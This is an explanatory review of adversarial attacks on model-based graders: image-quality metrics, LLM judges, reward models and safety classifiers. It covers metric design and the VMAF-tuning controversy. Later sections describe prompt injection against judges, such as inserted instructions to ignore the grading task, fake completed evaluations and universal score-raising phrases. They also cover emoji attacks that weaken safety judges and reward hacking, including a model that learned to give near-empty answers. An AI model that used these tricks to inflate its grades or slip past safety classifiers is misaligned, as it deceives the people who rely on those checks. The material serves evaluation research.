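# Adversarial robustness of model-based graders used in AI evaluation

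## Graders, quality judgements and adversarial inputs

A model-based grader is a trained model that scores or ranks the output of another system. Developers rely on graders because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A company comparing two video encoders, or two versions of a chatbot, may have many thousands of outputs to judge, too many to show to a panel of people, so it uses a model to predict the panel's ratings. A grader that predicts these ratings well on ordinary outputs can fail badly on outputs that someone has altered, or that an automatic process has selected, to score well. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a grader's scores remain accurate on such outputs.

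Most of the work on the problem comes from research on image quality and on language models. Image-quality researchers have run the most systematic experiments on defences, while language-model researchers have run the most recent ones. The graders in the two fields take very different inputs.

### Four kinds of grader

An image-quality metric predicts how good people would find a picture. The human data behind it are mean opinion scores, each the average of several people's ratings of one image. *KonIQ-10k* (Hosu, Lin and colleagues, 2019), a widely used collection, contains 10,073 photographs from a public archive, rated by 1,459 crowd workers with about 120 ratings per photograph. The photographs were chosen for naturally occurring faults, such as wrong focus or motion blur, whereas earlier collections mostly used clean pictures that had been damaged artificially. A full-reference metric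 compares an image with its undamaged original. A no-reference metric scores the image alone, so it can be used in the many cases where no original exists. It is also easier to attack, so *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks defences only for no-reference metrics.

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the items to evaluate and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. Pointwise evaluation takes one item and yields a score or label, while pairwise evaluation takes two and yields a preference. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 among the common scoring scales, and also includes yes/no questions and pairwise formats that allow a tie. Unlike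 an image-quality metric, a judge may never have trained on human ratings for its task. The prompt sets out the criteria instead, and researchers check afterwards how often the judge agrees with people.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Developers usually fit the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a single score means little without another to compare it with. The developer then uses the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Some developers replace the human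 annotators with a judge model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward model then approximates another model's approximation of what people value, and inherits that model's blind spots.

A safety classifier takes a message, an answer or a whole conversation and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often by applying a threshold to an estimated probability of harm. The human data come from annotators, who decide whether a text breaks a written policy. These kinds of grader overlap. A general language model with a safety rubric in its prompt acts as a safety classifier, and Gu and colleagues count serving as a reward model among a judge's roles.

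### The score and the quality judgement

Each of these graders returns a score meant to express a quality judgement, which is the rating or order that careful people would give. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an invented example of how the score can differ from that judgement. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A reward model bases 60% of its score on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, on which the answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer scores highest.

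The reward model scores the worst answer highest, by a small margin, but it would look sound in an ordinary test. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and over the answers that the language model normally gives, its scores correlate with true acceptability at about 0.88. A tester who drew two answers at random would see the worst one in only about 4% of draws. The flaw starts to matter when something searches for the highest reward, because the search ends at that rare answer.

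The numbers in this example share a scale, but the scores that real graders and real people give seldom do. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give. A grader that scored every item too high by the same amount would not be misspecified under this definition. Its error would do no harm when choosing between two chatbots, but it would do harm where a fixed threshold determines the outcome, as with a safety classifier.

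### Adversarial inputs, access and knowledge of the defence

An adversarial input is an item made or altered to raise the grader's score without improving the item's quality. Gushchin and colleagues use the standard formulation for images, which defines an attack on a metric *f* as the search for the altered image *x*′ with the highest score *f*(*x*′) among all images within distance ε of the original image *x*. They divide the score by the metric's range so that results for different metrics are comparable.

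The limit ε stops the attacker from raising the score by swapping in a better photograph. The most common distance is the maximum norm, under which a limit of 2/255 allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Other distances count the changed pixels or measure the Euclidean length of the whole change. Some attacks have no such limit and may recolour a large part of the picture in a way that still looks natural.

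Text has no equivalent of a pixel change too small to alter what an image shows, since one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, use a different safeguard. They start with a deliberately poor answer, check by hand that it is poor, and let the attack change only that answer, not the task or the reference answer. How much the answer may change depends on the attack.

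Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the grader. A white-box attacker has the grader's internal weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit items and read the results. With judges, there are several levels of access in between. Of the fifteen attacks that Li and colleagues assemble, eight transform the answer in a fixed way and need no feedback, three use the judge's verdicts, and one uses the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible outputs. The remaining three optimise the text on a model the attacker controls. If that model is only a stand-in, the attacker then submits the text to the real judge and hopes it works there too.

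Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. A non-adaptive attack targets the undefended grader, and the defender then applies the defence to the resulting inputs. An adaptive attack targets the grader and the defence together. Gushchin and colleagues test both. For the non-adaptive case, they prepare a fixed set of attacked images in advance. For the adaptive case, they build the defence into the metric so that the attacker's gradients pass through both. A white-box attack can therefore be non-adaptive if the attacker knows every weight of the metric but nothing about the defence. Li and colleagues also use "non-adaptive" for attacks that need no feedback from the judge, a meaning that concerns access to the grader rather than knowledge of the defence.

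### Deliberate attackers and unintended optimisers

In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is authorised to submit content. This could be a student whose exam a judge marks, a developer who enters a model in a benchmark, a programmer in a coding competition, or a user whose post goes through automatic moderation. The attacker controls only the submitted text, which may include instructions to the judge. They cannot change the judge's prompt or weights, intercept data in transit, or read the competing answer in a pairwise comparison. Their aim is to get the highest score in pointwise grading, or to have the judge prefer their answer in pairwise grading. Encryption and digital signatures do not prevent this attack, because the manipulated text comes from its authorised author and arrives intact. People can have similar motives for manipulating images. Gushchin and colleagues mention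 search engines that use quality metrics to rank pictures, and public benchmarks in which a developer gains from an inflated score.

The same result can occur without an attacker. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they adjust the language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. This training reinforces whatever scores well, for whatever reason. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term over-optimisation for the regime in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward strictly falls.

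Training against a reward model resembles an attack fairly closely. Like ε, the penalty limits how far the search can stray, but it constrains the distribution of answers as a whole, not each individual answer. The usual training methods need only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, so they resemble black-box attacks that make an enormous number of queries.

Video compression offers an older example, though people disagree about whether to call it an attack. According to *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), VMAF, a full-reference video metric from Netflix, combines several simpler measures into one score that matches mean opinion scores. One of these measures, which includes a gain term, estimates how much of the original picture's information survives in the compressed version. Ordinary compression blurs the picture slightly and lowers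 the gain below 1. Sharpening or adding contrast raises the gain above 1, so the measure can exceed its value for a perfect copy, and the final score rises with it. Viewers do like some sharpening, but the VMAF score keeps rising past the point where they would object.

The open-source AV1 encoder libaom has an option that tunes its output to the VMAF metric. In the code from the Alliance for Open Media (2019), the encoder sharpens a frame slightly before compression, computes a score based on VMAF, and increases the sharpening in steps of 0.05, up to a fixed ceiling, for as long as the score rises. The score is the gain in VMAF over a baseline, multiplied by the ratio of the original frame's variance to the sharpened frame's, so that gains count for less when sharpening adds a lot of contrast. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, a proposal by Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner for another AV1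 encoder, applies the kind of sharpening known to raise VMAF scores without computing VMAF during encoding.

Gushchin and colleagues cite the libaom option as an example of how developers can exploit a metric's weaknesses to make their algorithms look better. Li, writing for Netflix, which built the metric, treats the option as a legitimate way to improve what viewers see. He objects more narrowly that people comparing how well two encoders compress can no longer tell how much of the gain comes from compression and how much from sharpening. The discount for contrast in the code fits Li's reading better than Gushchin and colleagues' harsher one. Netflix responded with a version of VMAF called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which caps the gain at 1. A further change to libaom, the Alliance for Open Media's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*, lets the encoder tune to NEG as well. Siniukov, Antsiferova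 and colleagues (2021) report in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* that preprocessing can also raise NEG scores, though by less.

The difference between the two sources of pressure matters in practice to a defender. A filter that looks for instructions to the judge may catch a cheating student. But a slightly oversharpened film contains no such instructions, and neither do the answers of a chatbot that has drifted towards long and confident responses because the reward model scored them highly.

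### Why a quality score is harder to defend than a label

Most research on adversarial defences concerns classifiers, models that name what a picture shows. Classifiers have an advantage over models that grade quality, because small changes to a picture can alter its quality without altering its correct label. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after noise has been added and a defender has blurred, cropped or compressed it to remove the noise. The defended classifier's internal scores may shift considerably, but its answer is still right as long as "cat" scores highest.

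Image quality, by contrast, is continuous, and nearly everything that happens to an image affects it. The attack may make the picture look worse, so that the rating people gave the original is too high for the attacked version. Gushchin and colleagues, who met this problem when training metrics on attacked images, note that having people rate all such images again is impractical. The defence also changes the quality. Blurring may remove real detail along with the adversarial noise. A denoising program may instead improve a photograph that was grainy before the attack, in which case the defended metric returns a good score for a picture that deserved a poor one.

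Gushchin and colleagues therefore require a defence to restore both the score the image had before the attack and its original perceptual quality, including any faults it already had. For purification defences, which alter the input before grading, they combine these requirements in one formula. The ideal purified image *x*″ minimises |*f*(*x*″) − *f*(*x*)| + λρ(*x*″, *x*), where *x* is the original image, *f* is the grader's score, ρ measures the distance between the two images, and λ sets the relative weight of the second requirement. The formula states only a goal, because the defender receives the attacked image and has neither *x* nor its score.

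The first demand carries over easily to text, but the second does so only in part. Li and colleagues ask that a defence keep the judge's verdicts faithful to the intended criteria on both honest and manipulated answers, with few false alarms. A filter that deletes a suspicious passage may also delete a good argument, much as blurring an image removes detail. Pairwise verdicts resemble class labels and can similarly tolerate some small disturbances when one answer is clearly better, but a small disturbance is enough to flip the verdict when the answers are nearly equal. Safety classifiers come closest to the ordinary case, because a dangerous set of instructions usually remains dangerous after light rewording, so its correct label doesn't change.

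## How attacks and defences are measured

A researcher who attacks an image has the original, its score and usually human ratings of it, which a real defender lacks. The researcher can therefore measure how much of the grader's normal behaviour a defence restores. Researchers use different measures for image-quality metrics, judges and reward models. All of these measures have weaknesses, some of which can make a poor defence look good or a failed attack look successful.

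### Score error, rank correlation and image similarity

Gushchin and colleagues test purification defences mainly by score error, which is the average over all test images of

|*f*(*P*(*x*′)) − *f*(*x*)| / range(*f*) × 100%

Here *f* is the metric, *x* the original image, *x*′ the attacked image and *P* the purification step. Suppose an attack raises an image's score from 50 to 80 on a 100-point metric, and purification lowers it to 55. The score error is 30% without the defence and 5% with it. Across the seven metrics and fourteen attacks in the benchmark, the error without a defence averaged 60.25%.

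Part of the remaining error may come from the defence, because purification also changes the scores of unattacked images. The benchmark therefore includes a second version of score error, which replaces *f*(*x*) with *f*(*P*(*x*)), the score of the original image after the same purification. If purification also raises the original's score from 50 to 55, this second error is zero. In that case, the defence has removed the attack's entire effect on the score, and the remaining five points come from purification.

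The second version of the metric can be useless on its own. If a purification step turned every picture into the same grey rectangle, attacked and original pictures would get identical scores and the error would be zero. Comparison with the unpurified original would reveal the problem, so the two versions are best used together.

Neither version shows the direction of the error. A defence that leaves ten points of the attack's effect in place has the same error as one that overcorrects by ten points, although only the first still benefits the attacker. Results also vary widely around the averages, with a reported spread of 56.59 points either side of the undefended figure of 60.25%. Gushchin and colleagues define a metric's range as the largest possible difference between the scores of any two images, which would make an error above 100% impossible, yet they report 110.31% for one defence,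 a sharpening filter, under adaptive attack. The range they used in practice must be narrower than the one they define, and the attacks must have pushed scores outside it.

Rank correlation compares the metric's scores with human ratings instead of with its own earlier scores. Spearman's coefficient compares the images' ranking by human rating with their ranking by the metric. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an image's two ranks and *n* is the number of images. Gushchin and colleagues compute it on purified clean images and on purified attacked images. The clean figure matters because a defender who cannot tell which images are attacked has to purify all of them. Without a defence, the coefficient was 0.748 on clean images and 0.453 on attacked ones.

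An attack that added exactly 30 points to every image's score would leave their order unchanged, so the rank correlation coefficient would not change either. Score error and rank correlation can therefore give different results for the same defence. Rank correlation's failure to detect such a shift matters more in practice than in the benchmark, where the researchers attack every image. Someone trying to win a ranking would attack only one image, and 30 extra points would move it above many of the others.

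The last measure in the benchmark checks whether purification has preserved the picture. This quality score is the average of

SSIM(*P*(*x*′), *x*) + PSNR(*P*(*x*′), *x*) / 40

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared difference between pixels in decibels, with higher values for closer images. Both measure closeness to the original, not how good the picture looks. Flipping an image left to right barely affects its quality but moves almost every pixel, so the flipped image scores only 0.55. Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that the score misjudges flips, crops and rotations.

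The highest quality score in the comparison, 1.93, is for attacked images that were not purified. This follows from the formula, because an attack that changes each colour value by at most two steps out of 255 keeps PSNR above 42 decibels. That alone makes the second term exceed 1. Skipping purification preserves the picture very well but leaves the 60.25% score error in place, so the quality score is informative only alongside score error or rank correlation.

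### Score changes in pointwise judging

Li and colleagues start from deliberately poor answers and measure pointwise attacks by the score difference rate (SDR). This is the average of 0.1 × (*s*₁ − *s*₀), where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the judge's scores out of ten before and after the attack. A rise from 3 to 8 gives 0.50. The weakness of SDR is that it also counts score increases that the answer deserves. An attack may improve the answer by accident, for example when an automatic search for a higher score corrects a mistranslation.

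The improved score difference rate (iSDR) subtracts the change in content quality:

iSDR = average of [0.1 × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) − (*q*₁ − *q*₀)]

A separate evaluator compares the answer with a reference and rates its quality from 0 to 1, both before the attack (*q*₀) and after it (*q*₁). If the judge's score rises from 3 to 8 while quality falls from 0.40 to 0.30, iSDR is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The 0.10 is added because the answer deserved a lower score after the attack than before.

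Pointwise attack success rate is the share of items with an iSDR above zero, which is a very low threshold. If the judge's score stays at 3 while content quality falls from 0.40 to 0.35, iSDR is 0.05 and the attack counts as a success. The rule has some justification, because a judge should lower its score when an answer gets worse. But a fall of 0.05 equals half a point on the judge's scale, and these judges give whole-number scores, so even a perfectly accurate judge may be unable to reflect it in the score. The rule can also count an attack that lowers the score as a success. If the score falls from 3 to 1 and content quality falls from 0.40 to 0.10, iSDR is −0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10.

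The threshold also gives ineffective attacks a high success rate. If an edit never changes the judge's score, and slightly improves content quality as often as it slightly worsens it, about half of the items would have a positive iSDR and the edit would appear to succeed on them.

The average iSDR is a useful check on attack success rates. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5 had a mean success rate of 82.82% but a mean iSDR of only 0.118, a little over one point out of ten. Attacks succeeded almost equally often against general-purpose models (75.63%) and models tuned for judging (75.50%), but the mean iSDR was 0.133 for the general-purpose models and 0.277 for the tuned ones, so the attacks distorted the tuned judges' scores about twice as much.

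All of these figures depend on the content evaluator. For translations and summaries, this is BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of text, so measuring how easily one learned grader can be fooled relies on another. Li and colleagues compared BLEURT with human ratings of correctness on 200 manually selected outputs and found a Spearman correlation of 0.868. This shows that BLEURT ranks answers in roughly the right order, but not that a change of 0.1 in BLEURT is equivalent to one point from the judge, which the subtraction in iSDR assumes. A good overall correlation also doesn't guarantee accuracy on text that an attacker has altered.

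For code, the evaluator is CodeBLEU, which compares a program with a reference by wording, syntax and data flow. Human auditors found 113 pairs in which the attack had left the main code intact and its quality unchanged, but CodeBLEU registered a change in 26 of them. Each false drop in CodeBLEU raises iSDR, and if the judge's score has not changed, the attack is wrongly counted as a success. For mathematics, the evaluator checks whether the final answer is correct. Where no reliable evaluator exists, Li and colleagues treat the content as unchanged, which makes iSDR equal to SDR.

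### Pairwise success and the missing baseline

In pairwise tests, the judge sees the attacked answer next to the reference answer, once in each order. Li and colleagues define pairwise attack success as

(1 / 2*N*) × Σ [1(*p*₊ ≠ ref) + 1(*p*₋ ≠ ref)]

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the verdicts in the two orders, *N* is the number of pairs, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of verdicts in which the judge fails to pick the reference. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues describe success as the judge selecting the poor answer. The formula is looser, since a tie or an unreadable verdict would count too.

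The formula does not subtract mistakes that the judge makes without an attack. A judge that always picked the first answer would fail in one of the two orders every time, so its pairwise attack success rate would be 50% even without an attack. The strongest attack in the tests, which combines several manipulations of the answer, reached 51.06%. The attack may still have had an effect, but this number alone cannot show how large it was. On mathematics problems, the average rate was 6.8% for the judge Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B. Mistral may be much easier to manipulate, or it may be unable to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

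Researchers who attack image classifiers usually avoid this problem by counting only items that the model got right before the attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks on classifiers, includes this condition in its definition of attack success. Another remedy is to run the unaltered items through the same test and report both rates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. Based on its experiments with repeated requests, it also recommends giving the unaltered requests as many tries as the attack.

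Li and colleagues' tests with more than two candidates have a similar problem. They report that the attacked answer comes first less often as the number of candidates grows from two to ten, with the sharpest drop between two and three, and conclude that extra candidates make an attack harder. A judge choosing at random would produce the same pattern, because the attacked answer's chance of winning would fall from 50% with two candidates to 33% with three and 10% with ten.

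Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the criterion of success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each rate measures its own accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison when they conclude that comparing answers is somewhat safer than scoring them singly because pairwise failures are less frequent than pointwise manipulation. In the judge tests, a pointwise attack succeeds if it produces any positive iSDR, while a pairwise attack succeeds only if the judge fails to prefer the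 reference to a poor answer. The second criterion is much harder to meet, so we would expect lower pairwise rates even if the two formats were equally easy to manipulate.

### Reward models and the gold standard

Because reward scores have meaning only in comparison, researchers define success against a reward model by order. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack as successful if it produces two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, for which

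*R*(*y*₁) > *R*(*y*₂) while *R*gold(*y*₁) < *R*gold(*y*₂)

*R* is the reward model under attack, and *R*gold is a gold standard that represents true human preference. The Adv-RM attack trains a language model to write answers that *R* scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.

Two answers of nearly equal quality can satisfy this rule by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a stricter rule for experiments in which a reward model supplies the gold scores. The target must score the attacked answer above the average for an ordinary language model's answers, and the gold model must score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. They describe this cutoff as the bottom 5% of ordinary answers, though under a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%. The choice of rule greatly affects the measured success of weak attacks. TextFooler, an older method that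 replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the first rule and on none under the second. Adv-RM succeeded on all test prompts under both rules.

The gold standard in those experiments was Llama-Nemotron 70B, a reward model from Nvidia. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked that model directly, and human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks. The perfect score against the smaller models therefore shows that the attack can produce answers on which two reward models disagree, but not how people would have judged those answers.

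The researchers had people and two general language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judge the attacks on Llama-Nemotron and two other leading reward models. The table gives attack success according to the people and each language model.

| Reward model under attack | Attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
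| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |

Llama-Nemotron would look fairly robust to Adv-RM if Llama 405B were the gold standard, but it looks very vulnerable when judged by humans. The 59-point gap between the human and Llama 405B figures is far too large to be sampling error, since their standard errors are about 5 and 4 points respectively. The 12-point gap between the human and DeepSeek-R1 figures could be partly chance.

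Bukharin and colleagues suggest that model judges underestimate the attack's success because the same answers fool them too. If so, models are least reliable as a gold standard for attacks that work on many graders. Llama-Nemotron and Llama 405B belong to the same model family and may share weaknesses, although the experiment did not test this. The procedures also differed. Four annotators assessed 50 samples per method and could call two answers similar in quality. The language models judged 128 prompts, and their preferences counted only if they chose the same answer in both orders. If Llama 405B's preference changed with the order, the attack counted as a failure even though the judge had not really been fooled.

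Model verdicts can also overstate an attack's success. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts gave TextFooler a 56% success rate against the Skywork model, nearly three times the rate based on human verdicts. One plausible reason is that swapping synonyms makes a text slightly clumsy, which can affect a model's verdict even when a person would call a tie. No fixed correction would turn model verdicts into human ones, because the error changes in size and direction with the attack and the target.

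### Counting the edits an attack needs

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid the need for new judgments by using pairs of answers already labelled preferred and rejected. They edit only the rejected answer, and an attack succeeds when the edited answer outscores the preferred one. Before testing, they drop every prompt on which any of the reward models already ranks a rejected answer first, so that existing errors do not count as successful attacks. This filter leaves the easier prompts. When the two answers' scores are close, a small change could reverse the ranking, so the reward models are probably more vulnerable in these cases than the results suggest.

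A separate test inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counts any rise in its score as a successful attack. The base reward model failed this test in 2.33% of cases, while attacks that edited words or characters succeeded more than 93% of the time. The success criteria differ so much that the two figures are little help in judging which attack is more dangerous.

When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate no longer distinguishes one grader from another, so Tamber and colleagues also report the average number of edits an attack needs. One attack uses a language model to propose plausible replacement words. It needed an average of 48.6 edits against the base reward model and 83.1 against an adversarially trained one, so the attack had become considerably harder, even though its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%.

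The average edit count understates the grader's robustness if many attacks fail. The search stops after 512 edits, and the researchers record every failure as 512, however many more edits it would have taken. Counts from different attacks are not comparable, because an edit may be a single swapped character in one attack and a whole new word in another. Tamber and colleagues also observe that some plausible word replacements may be valid, in which case a slightly higher score need not be an error.

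### Attack budget and knowledge of the defence

An attack that fails after a thousand tries may succeed after a hundred thousand. Tamber and colleagues measured this on retrieval models, not reward models. Retrieval models score how well a passage answers a search query. The attacks used simple edits to characters and words, and succeeded if an irrelevant passage ranked first in the results. The smaller search allowed 128 steps with 64 candidate texts at each step, or about 8,000 texts. The larger one allowed 512 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 131,000.

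| Retrieval model | Success with the smaller search | Success with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarially trained | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training appears to stop most of the attacks with the smaller search, but more than three quarters still succeed with the larger one. The training helped in both cases, but anyone who saw only the first column would greatly overestimate how much.

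Budgets can also change which attack looks strongest. *Back in Black* gives the example of two attacks on the same image classifier with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. These rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same limits on queries and on the size of the change, and measured that size in the same way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the ranking of two jailbreak methods reversed when their budgets changed. The number of attempts per item also matters. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%. Chouldechova and colleagues find published studies that compare success rates based on a single attempt with rates based on the best of many.

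What the attacker knows about the defence can matter as much as the attack budget. In Gushchin and colleagues' tests, flipping the image before grading cut score error to 9.78% when the attacks targeted the undefended metric, but the error was 88.30% against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Cropping had a higher error than flipping in the first test (15.99%) but a much lower one in the second (22.23%), so a defender who relied on the non-adaptive results would have chosen the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

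A missing adaptive result is not evidence that a defence is strong. The benchmark has no adaptive result for ordinary JPEG compression because the adaptive attacks need gradients, and JPEG compression does not provide usable ones. A version of JPEG that does provide them had 11.87% error under non-adaptive attacks and 32.40% under adaptive ones. The non-adaptive figures may also somewhat overstate robustness, because Gushchin and colleagues report each adjustable defence at the setting that gave the highest rank correlation on the attacked images.

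Li and colleagues did not test attacks designed around the defence, and they gave their search-based attacks a fixed number of iterations. They acknowledge both limits. Their reported attack success rates against defended judges are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what an attacker who knew the defence and ran more iterations could achieve.

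## How attacks raise a score without raising quality

A grader's score depends on features that usually accompany quality, such as sharp edges in a photograph or a confident tone in an answer. An attacker can add these features to an item without making it better. Language-model judges are also vulnerable because they receive their instructions and the answer as a single piece of text, so they can treat part of the answer as an instruction.

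### Pixel changes that follow the gradient

Most white-box attacks on image-quality metrics follow the gradient, changing every colour value in the direction that raises the score. To a first approximation, changing each value by ε raises the score by

ε × Σ |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

where *f* is the metric and the sum runs over all colour values *x*ᵢ. No term is negative, so tiny effects accumulate. The test images of Gushchin and colleagues measure 512 by 384 pixels and have 589,824 colour values. If each permitted change added only 0.0001 points on a 100-point metric, the total would be about 59 points. Random noise of the same strength would raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, for a typical net effect of less than 0.1 points. A metric that copes well with ordinary noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

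Real metrics are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Attacks usually deal with this by taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and keeping the image within the permitted distance of the original. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) describes this method.

Some attacks also try to make their changes less noticeable. One of the fourteen attacks in Gushchin and colleagues' benchmark uses an edge filter to decide where to place the change, since noise is harder to see around edges and texture. Two others track a full-reference metric during the search to keep the attacked image close to the original. One of these, MADC, was originally a way to compare metrics. It produces a pair of images that one metric scores as differently as possible while the other scores them the same, so a person looking at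 the pair can tell which metric is wrong. Other attacks recolour the picture or shift parts of it slightly.

### Reusable patterns and search without gradients

Attacking every image separately takes a lot of computation. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, instead trained one pattern of pixel changes for each of seven metrics and added it to video frames before compression. The attacker needs the metric's weights to make the pattern, but anyone can then add it to an image. If the same pattern raises the scores of unrelated pictures, the metric must be responding to the pattern rather than to what the pictures show.

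A compromise is to train a neural network that produces a separate pattern for each image in a single pass. According to *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023), this is much faster than taking repeated gradient steps and works better than one universal pattern.

Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different copies of an image, or try random changes and keep those that raise the score. Five of the fourteen attacks in the benchmark work this way. They are so slow that Gushchin and colleagues ran them on 50 images instead of the full 1,000.

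Gushchin and colleagues applied each attack at three strengths to the seven undefended metrics. Across these tests, the average score error was 60.25%, and rank correlation fell from 0.748 to 0.453 because the attacks raised some images' scores much more than others.

### Word edits and irrelevant text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can replace, add or remove a token but cannot change it by a tiny amount. As with pixels, edits chosen for their effect on the score appear to do far more damage than arbitrary ones. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) tested judges on text with missing spaces, altered capitals, extra punctuation or swapped words, and their performance fell by less than 0.1 on every dataset. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, attacks that searched for the most effective word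 and character edits defeated a reward model more than 93% of the time. The two studies used different graders and success criteria, so the comparison is rough.

Some edits exploit the way a model divides words into tokens. Al Masoud and colleagues describe the Emoji Attack, which inserts emojis inside words to break them into fragments that a safety judge recognises less well. Across ten judges, the attack reduced detection of unsafe text by 12% on average. ShieldLM's detection rate for unsafe answers fell from 71.9% to 3.5% when the emojis were combined with one particular jailbreak. Cheerful emojis made a "safe" verdict more likely, while negative ones made it less likely.

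Irrelevant text can also raise a score. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, covered in the same survey, the "answer" was only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that might open a worked solution. Judges meant to check correctness accepted these answers, sometimes in 80% of cases or more, depending on the judge and the phrase. Larger models were more vulnerable, possibly because they tend to solve the problem themselves instead of evaluating the given answer. One language model learned to exploit the same weakness on its own during training and began to produce almost empty answers.

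Tone can also affect a judge's verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Like the 80% above, this figure is the largest effect found, not a typical one.

Short phrases can also work like the universal pixel patterns. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Raina and colleagues used a small open model to find phrases of as few as four words that raise scores on almost any text. The same phrases also worked on Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They had less effect in pairwise comparisons, where one phrase has to produce opposite verdicts depending on whether the attacked answer comes first or second.

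### Text that addresses the judge

Prompt injection places text in the answer that the judge may treat as an instruction or as part of its own prompt. Six of the fifteen attacks that Li and colleagues assemble insert fixed text of this kind. Some insert an instruction to ignore the judging task, while others insert an imitation of a completed evaluation or reasoning in the answer's favour. The combined attack uses several of these together.

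*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested prompt injection on five judges and four tasks. An attack counted as successful if it changed the score by at least two points or reversed a pairwise verdict. A plain instruction to give a particular score succeeded in 57.5% to 66.7% of attempts on three open models, 32.4% on GPT-4 and 29.8% on Claude 3 Opus. Adding a long run of rare words, a trick from the winning entry in a public competition to mislead judges, lowered the success rate on all five. An automatic search that used the judge's feedback raised the rate to 45.7% on GPT-4 and 73.8% on the weakest model, Gemma-3-4B. But on Llama-3.2-3B, the plain instruction did slightly better than the search (60.1% against 58.2%).

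These rates may overstate what a content author could achieve, because the two-point rule counts falls in the score as well as rises. The study also includes attacks that alter the judge's system prompt, which a student or benchmark entrant could not do. Al Masoud and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the two models date from 2023 and 2024.

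### Differences between tasks and prompts

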